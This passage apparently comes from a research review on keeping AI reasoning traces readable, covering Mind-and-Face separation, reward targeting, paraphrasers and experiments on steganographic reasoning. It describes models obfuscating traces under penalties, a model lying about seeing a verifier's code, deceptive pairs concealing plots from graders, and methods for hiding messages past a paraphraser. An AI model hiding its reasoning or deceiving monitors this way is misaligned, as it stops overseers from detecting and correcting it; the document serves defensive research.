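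At the other extreme, the Face is small and frozen, and only the Mind learns. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' research note proposed training a strong model to help a weaker one earn the highest possible reward, with the weaker model's weights fixed during the episode. The original aim was to prevent sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), since the strong model would gain nothing by flattering the weak one. The commenter thought this might also reduce reward hacking, if the weak model could understand and refuse to carry out a proposed hack.

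This is probably the worst arrangement for the trace if the strong model learns from the full reward. A frozen Face never learns to be more discreet, so the gap of 0.5 lasts until the Mind stops writing open traces. A refusal also lowers the reward. In the verifier task, if the Face refused to submit a number copied from the file, every cheat described openly in the trace would fail, while a trace that gave the number without its source would pass. The weak model's refusals would then act as a monitor whose verdict enters the reward, with the result that Baker and colleagues found.

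The same thing can happen on a smaller scale even when the Mind learns only from task success. If a Face has learned from its own training to avoid anything that sounds like cheating, the Mind does better at the task when its trace doesn't sound like cheating. Separate weights and a separate reward don't remove that incentive, because the Mind's success still depends on how the Face uses the trace.

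| Version | What the Mind learns from | What the Face learns from | Remaining pressure on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the full reward | Task success and approval | Task success and approval | Conditional spillover, which weakens as the Face learns |
| Face alone on approval | Task success | Task success and approval | Only through traces that the Face refuses or fails to use |
| Mind finished first | Nothing further | Approval | None while the Face trains |
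| Frozen Face | Task success and approval | Nothing | Conditional spillover, which doesn't weaken |

One advantage of a frozen Face is that it keeps reading text as it did before, whereas two models that train together can both adapt to a private way of using words. Demski discussed a similar arrangement, in which a trained planner writes for a frozen model. The person he was talking with thought that more than 99% of the information would be best conveyed in text people can understand. Demski was less sure, because language models may respond to odd strings of text that mean nothing to a person, much as image classifiers misread pictures with imperceptible changes. Training could find them without anyone looking for them. He thought researchers could check how common such strings are. Kokotajlo's proposal also included a paraphraser, partly to scramble such messages.

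Another suggestion is to repeat the separation at every step of a long task. It builds on MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to a judge's opinion of that step alone, so that a model gains nothing by preparing a hack several steps ahead. In the suggested version, the model would think privately about how to win approval for its next step, then present only the step. A monitor reading the private text could catch hacks that take only one step. As described, though, the same model thinks and presents, so both kinds of spillover could still occur unless a second model presented the steps.

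### The first test

Marks and colleagues ran the first test of the idea in the object-detector puzzle, where the reward fell each time the final text used the word "detector". They used reinforcement learning to train two models together, one to write the trace and the other to write the answer. They called this setup a simplified version of Kokotajlo's proposal.

With a single model, the penalty usually made the word rare in both the trace and the answer. With two models, the word sometimes disappeared from the answer but remained in the trace, as intended. In other runs it became rare in the trace too, and the results varied widely between runs. The researchers interpreted this as "some positive evidence" for the technique.

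They also concluded that when the penalty still suppressed the word in the trace, conditional spillover was probably responsible, because separate weights rule out parametric spillover.

That inference is reasonable but inconclusive, because a model's vocabulary can change during training for reasons unrelated to a penalty. Comparing pairs of models trained with and without the penalty would isolate its effect, but the high variance means the comparison would need many runs. The result also concerns a single harmless word in a small model's traces, so it provides little evidence about whether a Mind would keep reporting a cheat while its Face left it out.

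### What a second model costs

One supporter of the design had assumed that companies would reject it as too expensive, and asked Marks and colleagues for figures. They named two sources of extra cost, which were keeping both sets of weights in memory and having the Face process the prompt and trace from the beginning before it can write anything. A transformer normally keeps the intermediate results for each token it has read in a key-value cache, but a model with different weights can't use them.

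The researchers put an upper limit on the computation by imagining a deliberately wasteful procedure. Both models run at every token, and the software keeps the Mind's prediction while the trace is being written and the Face's prediction afterwards. If the models are the same size, this takes twice the computation of one model, so a sensible procedure should take less. The computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so with a Face one-tenth the size of the Mind, even the wasteful procedure would cost only about

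1 + 0.1 = 1.1

times as much as the Mind alone.

Training in the terminal task with the judge penalty took about 30% longer for the same number of episodes. Those runs used the same model for both roles, and the researchers had not tried to optimise them. They expected a smaller Face or some engineering work to reduce the extra time. A company serving millions of users would have other expenses, such as keeping a second model available on its servers, but these numbers give little reason to think that computation alone makes the design impractical.

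Having a separate Face reread the trace could help a monitor. When one model writes both the trace and the answer, the answer can draw on internal results that the model stored while writing the trace but never put into words. A separate Face gets only the text, so the Mind has to write down anything the Face needs and can't work out from the request. This could lower the quality of answers, but it also means that more of the reasoning behind the answer has to appear in the trace, where a monitor can read it. The effect should be strongest with a weak Face, which can work out less on its own.

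Another commenter on the research note suggested giving a single model separate vocabularies for its trace and its answer, which would take fewer resources than using two models. A penalty on a word in the answer would then not directly lower the weights that produce the corresponding word in the trace. That might prevent the crude kind of spillover that Korbak suspected in the word experiments. The rest of the network would still be shared, so training the model to avoid a whole topic in its answers could also lead it to avoid that topic in its trace.

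### Planning for a deceptive Face

Demski accepted that only the Face would be trained to please people, but he noticed a new problem. The Mind is trained to think thoughts that help the Face, even though it isn't trained to deceive. If the Face earns approval by concealing something, those thoughts include working out what to conceal and how.

Demski described how this could go wrong later. In this scenario, a company trains a Mind and a Face together, discards the Face, and then tries to align the Mind. By then the Mind has practised reasoning about what gets past its graders. The alignment training destroys some of this ability but only hides the rest, because the network has developed internal structure for planning deceptions, and part of that structure still works when the plan can't appear in the trace.

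This is a conjecture about how skills transfer inside a network, and its strength depends on how the Mind is rewarded. If the Mind is rewarded for approval, planning for the Face can increase its reward. If it is rewarded only for task success, helping the Face conceal something earns nothing extra, except on tasks that themselves reward deception. If the developer finishes training the Mind before training the Face, the Mind never practices helping the Face. Demski's sequence also ends by training the Mind directly for alignment, and a developer who wants to keep the trace readable would have to be careful at that stage regardless of how the earlier stages were done.

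The reply to Demski was that the Face should be too weak to scheme. One participant thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, might be good enough to be the Face. A weak Face could carry out an elaborate deception only if the Mind planned it, and the plan would then appear in the trace, where a monitor could find it. If a Face could scheme cleverly without writing anything down, the participants saw no reason why the Mind couldn't too, and reading traces would then be unreliable under any design.

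Demski answered that a weak Face doesn't make the pair safe. A Mind that plots openly and a Face that carries out the plot together make a clever schemer. He was thinking of companies that use their current models to build the next ones, for example by having a model judge its successor's behaviour. A deceptive pair would be as dangerous in that role as one deceptive model, and small deceptions could grow from one generation to the next. He was less worried about the level of deception in o1 than about making the arrangement a standard part of much more capable systems.

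He suggested two ways to limit the damage. Before using the pair's judgements, a company could read the traces, by hand and with automated help, and throw out any example that involved deception. It could also collect only the honest examples and train a new system on them, starting from the same base model. Both methods depend on the traces being candid, so a company would have to use them while the Mind still had no reason to hide anything. They could also pass on a bias, because they would miss deceptions that don't show in the trace.

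The argument from weakness holds for complicated schemes but not for simple lies. Marks and colleagues' small model learned to claim that it couldn't see the verifier's code, and a Face of that size could learn the same lie without help from the Mind. The Mind's trace would then contain no plan to lie, although a candid trace might still mention the file and so contradict the Face's explanation.

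### Candid traces and honest answers

The design is meant to keep the trace candid, but it does nothing to make the answer honest and may make it less honest. In the bakery example, customers might give higher ratings to a reply that praises the idea and mentions rent as something to watch. A Face trained on those ratings would learn to write that kind of reply. The trace would still contain the Mind's judgment that the plan is hopeless, but the woman would rely on the Face's reply and sign the lease.

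Demski described misbehaviour as usually split between the two models. The Mind plots to deceive but says so honestly in its reasoning, and the Face conceals the plot in the answer. He thought OpenAI's report on o1 already showed this pattern within a single model. For detection, he considered the exact division of blame less important than the mismatch between an honest trace and a dishonest answer, which a monitor can find by comparing the two.

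He didn't claim that this would always work, but a lie detector that works sometimes is still better than none. He compared it to a parent giving a child a diary and showing no sign of reading it. The child might write honestly and reveal deceptions the parent would otherwise have missed, or might do something else.

With separate weights, a grader could also read the trace and the reply together and lower the score when the reply misrepresents the Mind's conclusion. With a single model, this would put pressure on the trace, because the model could satisfy the grader by making the trace as flattering as the reply. If the score is used to train only the Face, the Face can raise it only by reporting the conclusion more accurately. The developer would have to make an exception to grader blinding and ensure that this score was never used to train the Mind.

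Without a correction like this, the developer gets most of the benefit. Demski pointed out that companies will probably hide raw traces from users, as OpenAI did with o1, so a user can't check whether the model deceived her about a particular question. The company can see whether its model is generally deceptive, but it can choose whether to tell anyone or change the Face.

### Summaries of the trace

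Companies that hide raw traces often show users a summary, which may come from a separate model. When it does, a second model reads the trace and writes text for users, as in Mind and Face, but that text only describes the trace. The reasoning model still writes the answer and learns from the scores its answers get, so both routes of spillover remain.

A summariser can still relieve the legal and reputational pressure that Korbak and colleagues expect public traces to create. But if a grader scored the summaries and the reasoning model were trained on those scores, traces that produced pleasant summaries would become more common. This would be another case of conditional spillover, caused by grading the summary instead of the answer.

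The supporter who asked about costs imagined using all three models. The flagship model would be the Mind, and a Face would turn its trace and conclusion into a reply that people liked. A summariser would describe the trace accurately to users but leave out personal information and anything that could help someone make a biological weapon. The supporter found the existing summaries encouraging, because a company that already passes traces to a second model has done some of the engineering a Face would need.

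No developer is publicly known to train a Face for a released model. OpenAI's paper on its monitoring experiments mentioned the possibility of supervising only part of the trace. Kokotajlo hoped this referred to something like his design, but it could equally describe others, including a single model with one supervised section in its reasoning.

A commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* expected commercial pressure to work against this method. The commenter was apparently Kokotajlo, since he referred to his own documents on it. He ranked four kinds of system from most to least safe: models with little reasoning training, combined by ordinary software; models trained to reason at length, with protections such as a Face and a paraphraser; the same models without protections; and models that reason in their activations instead of in text. He predicted that ranking them by capability would exactly reverse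 the order. He thought that with enough research, companies might stay with the second kind for some time, possibly long enough to reach AI with general human-level abilities.

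## Splitting the reward between reasoning and answer

Reward targeting trains the reasoning trace only on task success. This closes the conditional route, which separate weights leave open. One of the researchers proposed it in the discussion below *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, and Drori and colleagues later tested it, both alone and together with Mind and Face.

### The change to the update

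Reward targeting departs from the usual practice, which *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes, of giving every token the same outcome reward. Write g_trace and g_answer for the gradients that make the trace and the answer more likely. Leaving out the learning rate, the ordinary update is

(R_task + R_output) × g_trace + (R_task + R_output) × g_answer

and the targeted update is

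R_task × g_trace + (R_task + R_output) × g_answer

The only difference is the missing R_output × g_trace, the source of conditional spillover.

OpenAI argues for leaving traces alone on the grounds that reinforcement learning teaches a model to treat its trace as a private space, where it can think anything without punishment. That is roughly true when the reward covers only task success. But if the reward also includes a penalty on the output, an ordinary update, which doesn't split the reward between trace and answer, punishes the trace for the answer that followed it.

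Reward targeting needs no second model or extra grader. The software has to identify where the trace ends and keep the two rewards separate until it computes the update. Many training programs combine them earlier. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* that GRPO adds up an attempt's rewards before comparing the total with the rest of its group. A developer using reward targeting would have to compare attempts twice, using task rewards for the trace and total rewards for the answer.

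### A shortcut that costs half a point

Suppose a model solves a task by a shortcut and always earns 1 point for it. An answer that mentions the shortcut loses 0.5. After a candid trace, which discusses the shortcut, the answer mentions it 80% of the time. After a silent trace, it does so 20% of the time. The average rewards are

candid: 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

silent: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

If half the traces are candid, the group's average is 0.75, and the two updates treat the traces as follows:

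| Trace | Ordinary reward | Compared with the group | Targeted reward | Compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6 | −0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent | 0.9 | +0.15 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary update makes silent traces more common. Under the targeted update, silent traces and other traces both receive a reward of 1, so their proportions stay the same. Both updates still train the model to leave the shortcut out of its answers, because an answer that mentions it receives 0.5 and one that omits it receives 1.

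The two updates differ more when the model needs its reasoning to do the task well. Suppose silent traces solve the task only 80% of the time, because the shortcut is hard to carry out without writing it down. Their ordinary reward is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, still higher than the 0.6 for candid traces. The ordinary update therefore favours silence even though silence makes the model worse at the task. The targeted update favours candour, because it uses a reward of 1 for candid traces and 0.8 for silent ones.

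The targeted update may take longer to reduce mentions, though. With the ordinary update, the model could cut mentions in its answers from 50% to 20% just by switching to traces that don't contain them. With the targeted update, it has to learn to leave them out of its answers even when its traces include them. The targeted update also doesn't reward reasoning that might help the model avoid a penalty, such as planning an answer's length in the trace to stay within a word limit.

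The targeted update also doesn't reward candour itself. It can stop a penalty from removing an admission, but it can't make a model write one that the task doesn't require. Without a penalty, the two updates are identical, so targeting would have changed nothing in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, which had no penalty and where most of the cheating still went unflagged.

Training pressure can also still reach the trace through the parametric route, because R_output × g_answer changes the weights that write the trace. In the example, candid and silent traces both get a reward of 1, so the reward does not correct any drift between them, and a small drift in each update could add up over a long run.

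That is the reason for pairing reward targeting with Mind and Face. Each remedy closes the route the other leaves open:

| | One model writes both | Separate Mind and Face |
|---|---|---|
| Trace learns from the full reward | Parametric and conditional spillover | Conditional spillover |
| Trace learns from task success only | Parametric spillover | Neither |

### Each remedy alone and both together

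Besides the runs with and without a penalty, Drori and colleagues trained models in the same three environments with reward targeting, with Mind and Face, and with both. The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. The reward is task success plus the output penalty, and detection is how often the penalty's test found the penalised content in the trace.

| Environment | Penalty, no remedy | Penalty, both remedies |
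|---|---|---|
| Terminal task, word penalty | Reward 1.0, detection 0 | Reward 1.0, detection 0.85 |
| Terminal task, judge penalty | Reward 0.45, detection 0.06 | Reward 0.53, detection 0.21 |
| Polynomial derivatives | High reward, detection near 0 | Reward 1.0, detection 0.26 |
| Questions with hints | High reward, low detection | Reward near 0, detection about as high as with no penalty |

In the terminal task, each remedy raised the detection rate on its own, and the two together raised it most. The researchers conclude that the combination eliminated spillover in this task while keeping the reward high. Under the judge penalty, the model earned a higher reward with both remedies than with neither, so its more open traces did not reduce its reward here.

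The two versions of the task measure different things. The word penalty was triggered by "verifier", the prompt's name for the file, so a trace can contain the word without admitting to anything. The judge looked for talk of reading the file's code, which is closer to an admission. The model could pass reliably only by cheating, but even without a penalty the judge's detection rate was only about 0.17. The remedies brought the rate back to that level or slightly above it, so the judge still did not detect such talk in most traces. The judge's instructions may be part of the reason, if they were as lenient as in the earlier experiments.

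In the polynomial task, the two remedies together restored most of the expanded derivatives that the penalty had removed, and the model still earned nearly full reward. Mind and Face alone helped very little, which suggests that the shared weights were not the main cause of the change. More likely, a trace that contained the expansion tended to lead to an answer that repeated it. The model would then have earned more by avoiding the expansion from the start, and targeting acts on that incentive.

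The remedies worked badly on the hints task. With either remedy alone, the traces mentioned the hint more often than in the penalty run, but the training reward was lower. With both, the traces mentioned the hint about as often as they did without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. That near-zero reward is an average over ten runs, so one unlucky run cannot explain it.

### What could explain the hints result

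Several explanations fit the figures, but all are conjecture. The training reward is a sum, so it can be near zero for different reasons. The model might answer correctly but keep mentioning the hint, so the penalty cancels the task reward, or it might stop mentioning the hint and get the questions wrong.

The first possibility fits the drawback described in the shortcut example. The Face reads a trace that discusses the professor's remark, and the natural way to explain the answer is to repeat the remark. A single model trained on the full reward can avoid this by dropping the remark from its trace, which makes it easy to leave out of the answer too. The two remedies together prevent this, so the Face has to learn to omit the remark even when the trace discusses it. If this is what happened, longer training might solve the problem, or the developer could teach the Face to leave out hints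 before training the two models together.

In the second case, the Face has learned to avoid the hint altogether, including the answer the hint gives, and can only guess. Guessing would still succeed 25% of the time with four options, as in MMLU, the multiple-choice test that the task's code draws on. A reward near zero would therefore also require something like occasional penalties or answers in the wrong format.

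Training two models at once may also have made learning unstable. The Mind earns reward only if the Face uses its trace well, and early in training the Face may not. But the same arrangement worked in the terminal and polynomial tasks, so some feature of the hints task would have to trigger the instability. One possibility is where the shortcut appears in the output. In the earlier terminal experiments, the Face could put the stolen number in a command that the judge never saw and write the explanation as separate text. In the hints task, a multiple-choice answer is harder to separate from its justification.

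Two measurements would narrow this down. Separate figures for correct answers and for penalties would show which half of the sum had failed. A researcher could also have a fresh Face, trained without the penalty, answer from the trained Mind's traces. If it picks the right options, the traces are adequate and the problem lies in what the trained Face has learned.

The failure matters because the hints task is one of the clearer tests of obfuscation. Drori and colleagues call the remedies promising in two environments, and think further work could make them need little extra computation and cause little loss of capability. They want frontier developers to test the remedies on larger models. Until someone explains the hints result, developers have little basis for predicting whether a new task will produce results like those of the terminal task or the hints task.

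### Scores that mix substance with appearance

Reward targeting assumes that the developer can separate a score into R_task and R_output. In the three environments, separate code computed these two numbers, but a preference model gives only one overall score. If it gives 6 out of 10 to tax advice that is both blunt and wrong about a deadline, the developer can't tell from the score how many points it deducted for bluntness.

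If the developer counts the whole score as R_task, the targeted update becomes the ordinary one. If the developer counts it all as R_output, the score doesn't train the trace at all, even to get deadlines right. A compromise is to have a second grader judge correctness alone, but if that grader is a language model, how the answer reads may still affect its score. In the shortcut example, suppose the correctness grader applies a tenth of the penalty. The candid trace then scores 0.96 and the silent one 0.99. The gap is 0.03 instead of 0.3, so the pressure is weaker but still present.

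A single score can also contain a hidden bias, as in Yan and Hewitt's task that rewarded models for preferring Gemini to Claude. By the end, the models favoured Gemini in 93% to 100% of cases, and their traces scored 0.01 to 0.04 out of 1 for monitorability. A developer who mistook that reward for a measure of good judgement would include it in R_task, and targeting would then apply it in full to the trace.

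Even rewards that come from separate programs can be hard to sort. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a tool with the correct arguments but omits the tag that should mark its reasoning. The format reward scores presentation, so a developer might naturally put it in R_output. Under reward targeting, the model would then never learn from that reward to write the tag, because the tag belongs to the trace.

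Zhai and colleagues route rewards to tokens in a different way, to make training more accurate. For each reward, their method has the model reread its own response twice, once with the information the grader used and once without it. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most are the relevant ones, and they receive more of that reward. If q is a token's relevance and q̄ the average over the response, the token's weight is

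(1 − β) + β × q / q̄

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the reward follows relevance. On questions that a model with three billion parameters had to turn into database queries, accuracy averaged 68.6%, compared with 67.3% when every token received an equal share of each reward. Sending rewards to different tokens can therefore help a model learn.

For an output penalty, however, this routing would probably make spillover worse. Telling the model that its answer must not mention the shortcut would change its predictions most at the words in the trace that mention the shortcut, so those words would receive the largest share of the penalty. Even an irrelevant token keeps a weight of at least 1 − β. Reward targeting instead sets the penalty's weight to zero for every token in the trace.

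A developer who can't split a score can still estimate how much pressure the score puts on the trace. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, a training method that samples several continuations from a point partway through a response and averages their rewards. The same procedure would work at the end of a trace. The developer could sample, for example, 100 answers after a trace that contains an admission and 100 after a copy with the admission removed, then compare the average scores. In the shortcut example, the difference would be about 0.3. If the edit also removed useful reasoning, some of the difference would reflect worse answers.

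### Agents that reason between actions

When an agent reasons again after each action, the software can still withhold the penalty from every reasoning trace. But later traces depend on earlier actions and explanations, which the penalty does train.

Take an agent with two turns, and suppose that its first explanation is either open about the shortcut or bland. After an open explanation, the second trace is candid 90% of the time, and after a bland one, 40%. With the same rates of mention as before, the second answer mentions the shortcut in

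0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of cases after an open explanation, and in

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

after a bland one. At half a point per mention, the bland explanation saves 0.15 points in the second turn, in addition to whatever it saves in the first. If the first explanation learns from the penalties of the whole attempt, training will favour blandness partly because it makes the next trace less candid. No trace token has received any of the penalty, yet the traces become harder to monitor.

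Using two models does not prevent this, because the Mind reads what the Face wrote in earlier turns. The developer could give each explanation only its own penalty, which would remove the 0.15 from the calculation. That penalty would still make the explanations blander, and a Mind that reads bland text may write blandly too. Showing the Mind only the earlier commands and their results would also prevent this influence, provided the commands contain no commentary.

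Models often reason in their actions too. A coding agent may explain its plan in a code comment, or keep notes in a file and read them back later. This is reasoning in any useful sense, but it is part of an action, so it is trained on the full reward. A developer could exempt comments and notes from the penalty, but people who use the code will read the comments, and the developer may have good reasons to train their content.

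It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The two remedies together worked well in the terminal task, which involved several turns with earlier commands and their output in view. But each attempt was simple, since the agent only had to open a file and submit a number. An agent that works for hours writes many explanations and rereads them many times, so a penalty on its answers has many more chances to influence its later reasoning.

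## Paraphrasing the reasoning

The Mind and Face method and reward targeting change which scores reach the reasoning trace. Neither stops a model from drifting into wording that only it can interpret, or from hiding one line of reasoning inside another. A paraphraser is meant to address both problems by rewording the trace and making the model continue or answer from the reworded version alone.

### From the original wording to the new one

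Suppose a model counting connected cells writes, "Row two joins row three, so the block now has seven cells." The paraphraser might return, "The block reaches seven cells, because the second and third rows connect." The software replaces the first sentence with the second. It also has to discard the internal results the model stored while writing the original, since the model could otherwise keep drawing on them. The model can still use the number and the reason for it, but not its original wording.

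The paraphraser stays fixed while the reasoning model trains, because two models that train together can develop a private code. In Kokotajlo's full version of Mind and Face, which Schulz describes, the paraphraser writes several versions of the Mind's trace and the Face reads one of them. A hidden message would then have to survive in whichever version the Face reads.

Rewording discourages linguistic drift during training. If the trace turns into a dialect the paraphraser can't follow, the reworded version loses part of the meaning and the answer gets worse. This lowers the reward, so training favors language the paraphraser understands. Rewording is also meant to disrupt steganography, in the hope that the paraphraser will treat the details that carry the hidden message as style and change them.

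Rewording can't restore what the model never wrote, and a false explanation stays false in new words.

A paraphraser also doesn't block any of the routes by which training pressure reaches the trace. It helps against that pressure only when the model must write out a plan in order to misbehave. The model then has to word the plan so that the monitor won't recognize it, and paraphrasing makes such wording less useful. Paraphrasing therefore supports the weakest point in the argument that models struggle to hide reasoning they need.

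Monitors should still be able to read the original reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a model may mention true things that its reasoning didn't require, and that the paraphraser may remove them. A likely example is a passing remark that a task looks like a test.

### Rewording once or after every step

The arrangement that takes the least compute rewords the finished trace once, just before the answer. The model still reads its own words while writing the trace, so it could encode all of its reasoning, and only the conclusion would have to survive the paraphrasing. A choice among eight options, for example, can be conveyed in three bits.

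In the stricter arrangement, the paraphraser rewrites the trace after each step or every few steps. If a model were reasoning in a secret code, every intermediate result would have to survive this rewriting, and losing one could ruin the rest of the calculation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* calls a model "paraphrase invariant" if its behaviour and performance stay about the same when its trace is paraphrased this way.

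Honest reasoning runs a similar risk. If the paraphraser garbles one step in a hundred, the chance that a trace of fifty steps comes through intact is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so about 39% of traces contain at least one garbled step. Some of these slips will be harmless, and the model may notice and correct others. But honest reasoning has an advantage here, because people and models often repeat and check their results in plain language, and each repetition gives the paraphraser another chance to get the meaning right.

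### Rewording during training or only in use

A developer can use the paraphraser while the reasoning model trains, after training, or both. Using it during training shapes the model's habits, because wording that the paraphraser destroys never helps to earn a reward. But any hidden code that survives paraphrasing can earn one. Schulz reports that earlier experiments found some hidden content can survive when models train against the paraphraser.

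If the developer adds the paraphraser only after training, the model has had no chance to adapt to it. If accuracy then stays about the same, the model probably wasn't relying on its exact wording to do the task. But nothing limited drift in the wording during training, so the developer may discover that the model depends on odd wording only after having paid for the training.

Schulz suggests a compromise for models that develop encoded reasoning when trained without a paraphraser. The developer would train the model with one paraphraser and deploy it with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that a code that survives the first won't survive the second.

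Wherever the test takes place, accuracy falls only if the hidden content was helping with the task that the developer measures. If a model used its wording to keep track of something else, such as whether anyone was watching, paraphrasing could remove that ability without lowering accuracy, so the test would miss the hidden content.

### Whether accuracy survived rewording

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from grade-school science to algebra word problems. For each question they collected 100 traces, averaging four sentences.

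A language model then reworded the beginning of a trace, first one sentence, then two, and so on. The original model continued from the reworded part and gave an answer. Lanham and colleagues didn't reword complete traces in one go because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and any paraphrase would preserve it. They also withheld the question from the paraphraser to keep it from improving the reasoning.

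On almost all the tasks, the model was about as accurate with the reworded beginning of the reasoning as with the original. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of reasoning was unlikely to come from anything encoded in its exact phrasing.

This test was easy to pass on most of the tasks because the trace improved accuracy little or not at all, so rewording it could remove little. On the algebra problems the model scored 28% without a trace and 43% with one, but no other task showed a gain above 4.4 percentage points, and on one of them reasoning lowered accuracy. The evidence against encoded reasoning therefore comes mainly from the algebra problems. The test was also limited because the model went back to its own wording after the reworded beginning, and because it was an ordinary chat model prompted to think step by step, without the long reinforcement learning that might teach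 a reasoning model to use a code.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes an experiment on a later Claude model trained to reason. The researchers trained base models to imitate its traces, using the original wording for some and a paraphrase by an older Claude model for others. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the models trained on paraphrases did nearly as well as those trained on the originals. If the original wording had carried important hidden steps, the models trained on paraphrases should have done much worse.

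How much this rules out depends on how thoroughly the paraphraser broke the link between wording and hidden content. A participant in the discussion thought it had broken at least a fifth of it. The part of the model's performance that came from encoded reasoning could then be at most

gap / 0.2 = 5 × gap

where the gap is the difference between the two groups of students. This came to about 7 percentage points, against more than 50 for the benefit of having a trace at all. A gap of 5 points in a future model would raise the limit to 25, and the participant said that this would be very concerning.

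A commenter asked for a harder test, in which another model rewords each chunk while Claude is still reasoning, so that Claude never sees the text it wrote. In an earlier exploratory version, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks had lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without any rewording. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing could therefore mean that the model lost a hidden message, or just that the new format distracted it.

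A finer measurement looks at the probability of individual answers. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a measure of "paraphrasability", which compares log-probabilities with the original trace and with a reworded one. For a prompt x, an answer y, a trace c and its paraphrase c′, such a comparison takes the form

log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x, c′)

A large positive difference means the answer depended on something the paraphraser removed. The researchers test the measure on models they trained to encode their reasoning, where they already know what is wrong.

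### How much hidden information got through

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, asked how much a model could hide if it tried. They first showed that encoded reasoning can help a model, by training GPT-3.5-Turbo to agree with a user's politics in a task where working out those politics took an intermediate step. Models that answered directly matched the user's views 54% of the time, compared with 80% for models that wrote down the step in a simple code supplied by the researchers, though two of the six training runs failed to learn the code. The advantage disappeared when the code words were random, so it came from the information in the code.

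The models of the time did not seem to use codes of their own accord, so Roger and Greenblatt could not test a paraphraser on natural cases. Instead they wrote programs that hid messages in text with the help of language models, and measured how much of each message survived:

1. The encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. The paraphraser rewords the answer.
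3. The decoder tries to recover the string from the reworded answer.
4. A judge scores the answer before and after rewording, to check that neither the hiding nor the rewording ruined it.

In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them. The prompts were 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics problems.

The measure of success is capacity, the average number of bits that get through. If each message has n bits and the decoder recovers the whole message in a share f of cases, Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

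C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For long messages, the capacity is roughly f × n. A 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in ten gives a capacity of about 2.5 bits, slightly less than f × n = 3 because the receiver can't be sure which messages arrived intact. The formula treats partly recovered messages as carrying no information, so it understates the capacity somewhat, though two other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

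Without a paraphraser, some of the codes carried many bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, nearly all of the codes carried fewer than 2 bits per answer, and only those that damaged the answers most carried more than 1 bit. Given the length of the answers, this corresponds to the paper's main result of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

A trace of 10 kilobytes, or some 1,700 English words, could therefore carry

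3 × 10 = 30 bits

and 30 bits are enough to pick one item from 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If the writer and the reader share a list of a billion plans, a trace of that length can tell the reader which one to follow. When the writer and the reader are the same model, the list could be something it already knows.

Without a shared list, 30 bits can spell out only about six arbitrary letters. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a model using the encoding as working memory for a hidden calculation could record one of eight possible states every 170 words or so. Llama 2, a smaller model that Roger and Greenblatt also used, had about 600 bits of freedom in its choice of words per kilobyte of its answers to the general instructions, about 200 times as much. They judged that a rate of 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. However, total capacity grows with length, so an agent that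 writes 100 kilobytes of reasoning could encode 300 bits.

The figure applies to the codes the researchers tested. It could be too high for real models, because the researchers' programs could use long calculations and prearranged keys that a model might be unable to learn. It could also be too low, because a much more capable model might discover irregularities in language that no researcher thought of. The researchers also left out codes designed to exploit the paraphraser's weaknesses, because they assumed that a developer would train the paraphraser after freezing the reasoning model's weights, when the model could no longer adapt to it. If a developer uses a paraphraser during training, the model could adapt to it.

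### Passing a message and reasoning covertly

In those measurements, the encoder already had its message. A model hiding its reasoning has to produce the message as it writes. At each step, it must read its last hidden result, work out the next one and hide that too, in text that seems to be about something else. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that this is much harder than hiding a message the model already has.

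The researchers compared three abilities: hiding a given message, reasoning openly in an illegible notation, and reasoning covertly inside ordinary-looking text. They turned off the models' reasoning traces and had the models do each task in their answers, so that poor control over the trace couldn't explain a failure.

Given only instructions and examples, eight capable models, including GPT-5.5, produced some messages that were both accurate and inconspicuous, but almost no covert reasoning that was both. The models hid the first few results correctly, then their accuracy fell to chance, probably because they had computed the early results internally and never read the hidden text back. In reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the illegible notation almost immediately and the messages in about a hundred steps. Its covert reasoning was still only 69% accurate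 after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then trained models on finished examples, so the models did not need to discover the behaviour. The two hidden tasks were keeping a running total and tracking a ball under five cups in a shell game. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

| Model | Running total, message | Running total, covert reasoning | Shell game, message | Shell game, covert reasoning |
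|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models never learned covert reasoning in five of the eleven cases. In the other six, learning it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as learning to hide a message. Schulz and colleagues suspect that covert reasoning is harder because the model has to do too many things at once for each token it writes, but they did not design the experiments to test this.

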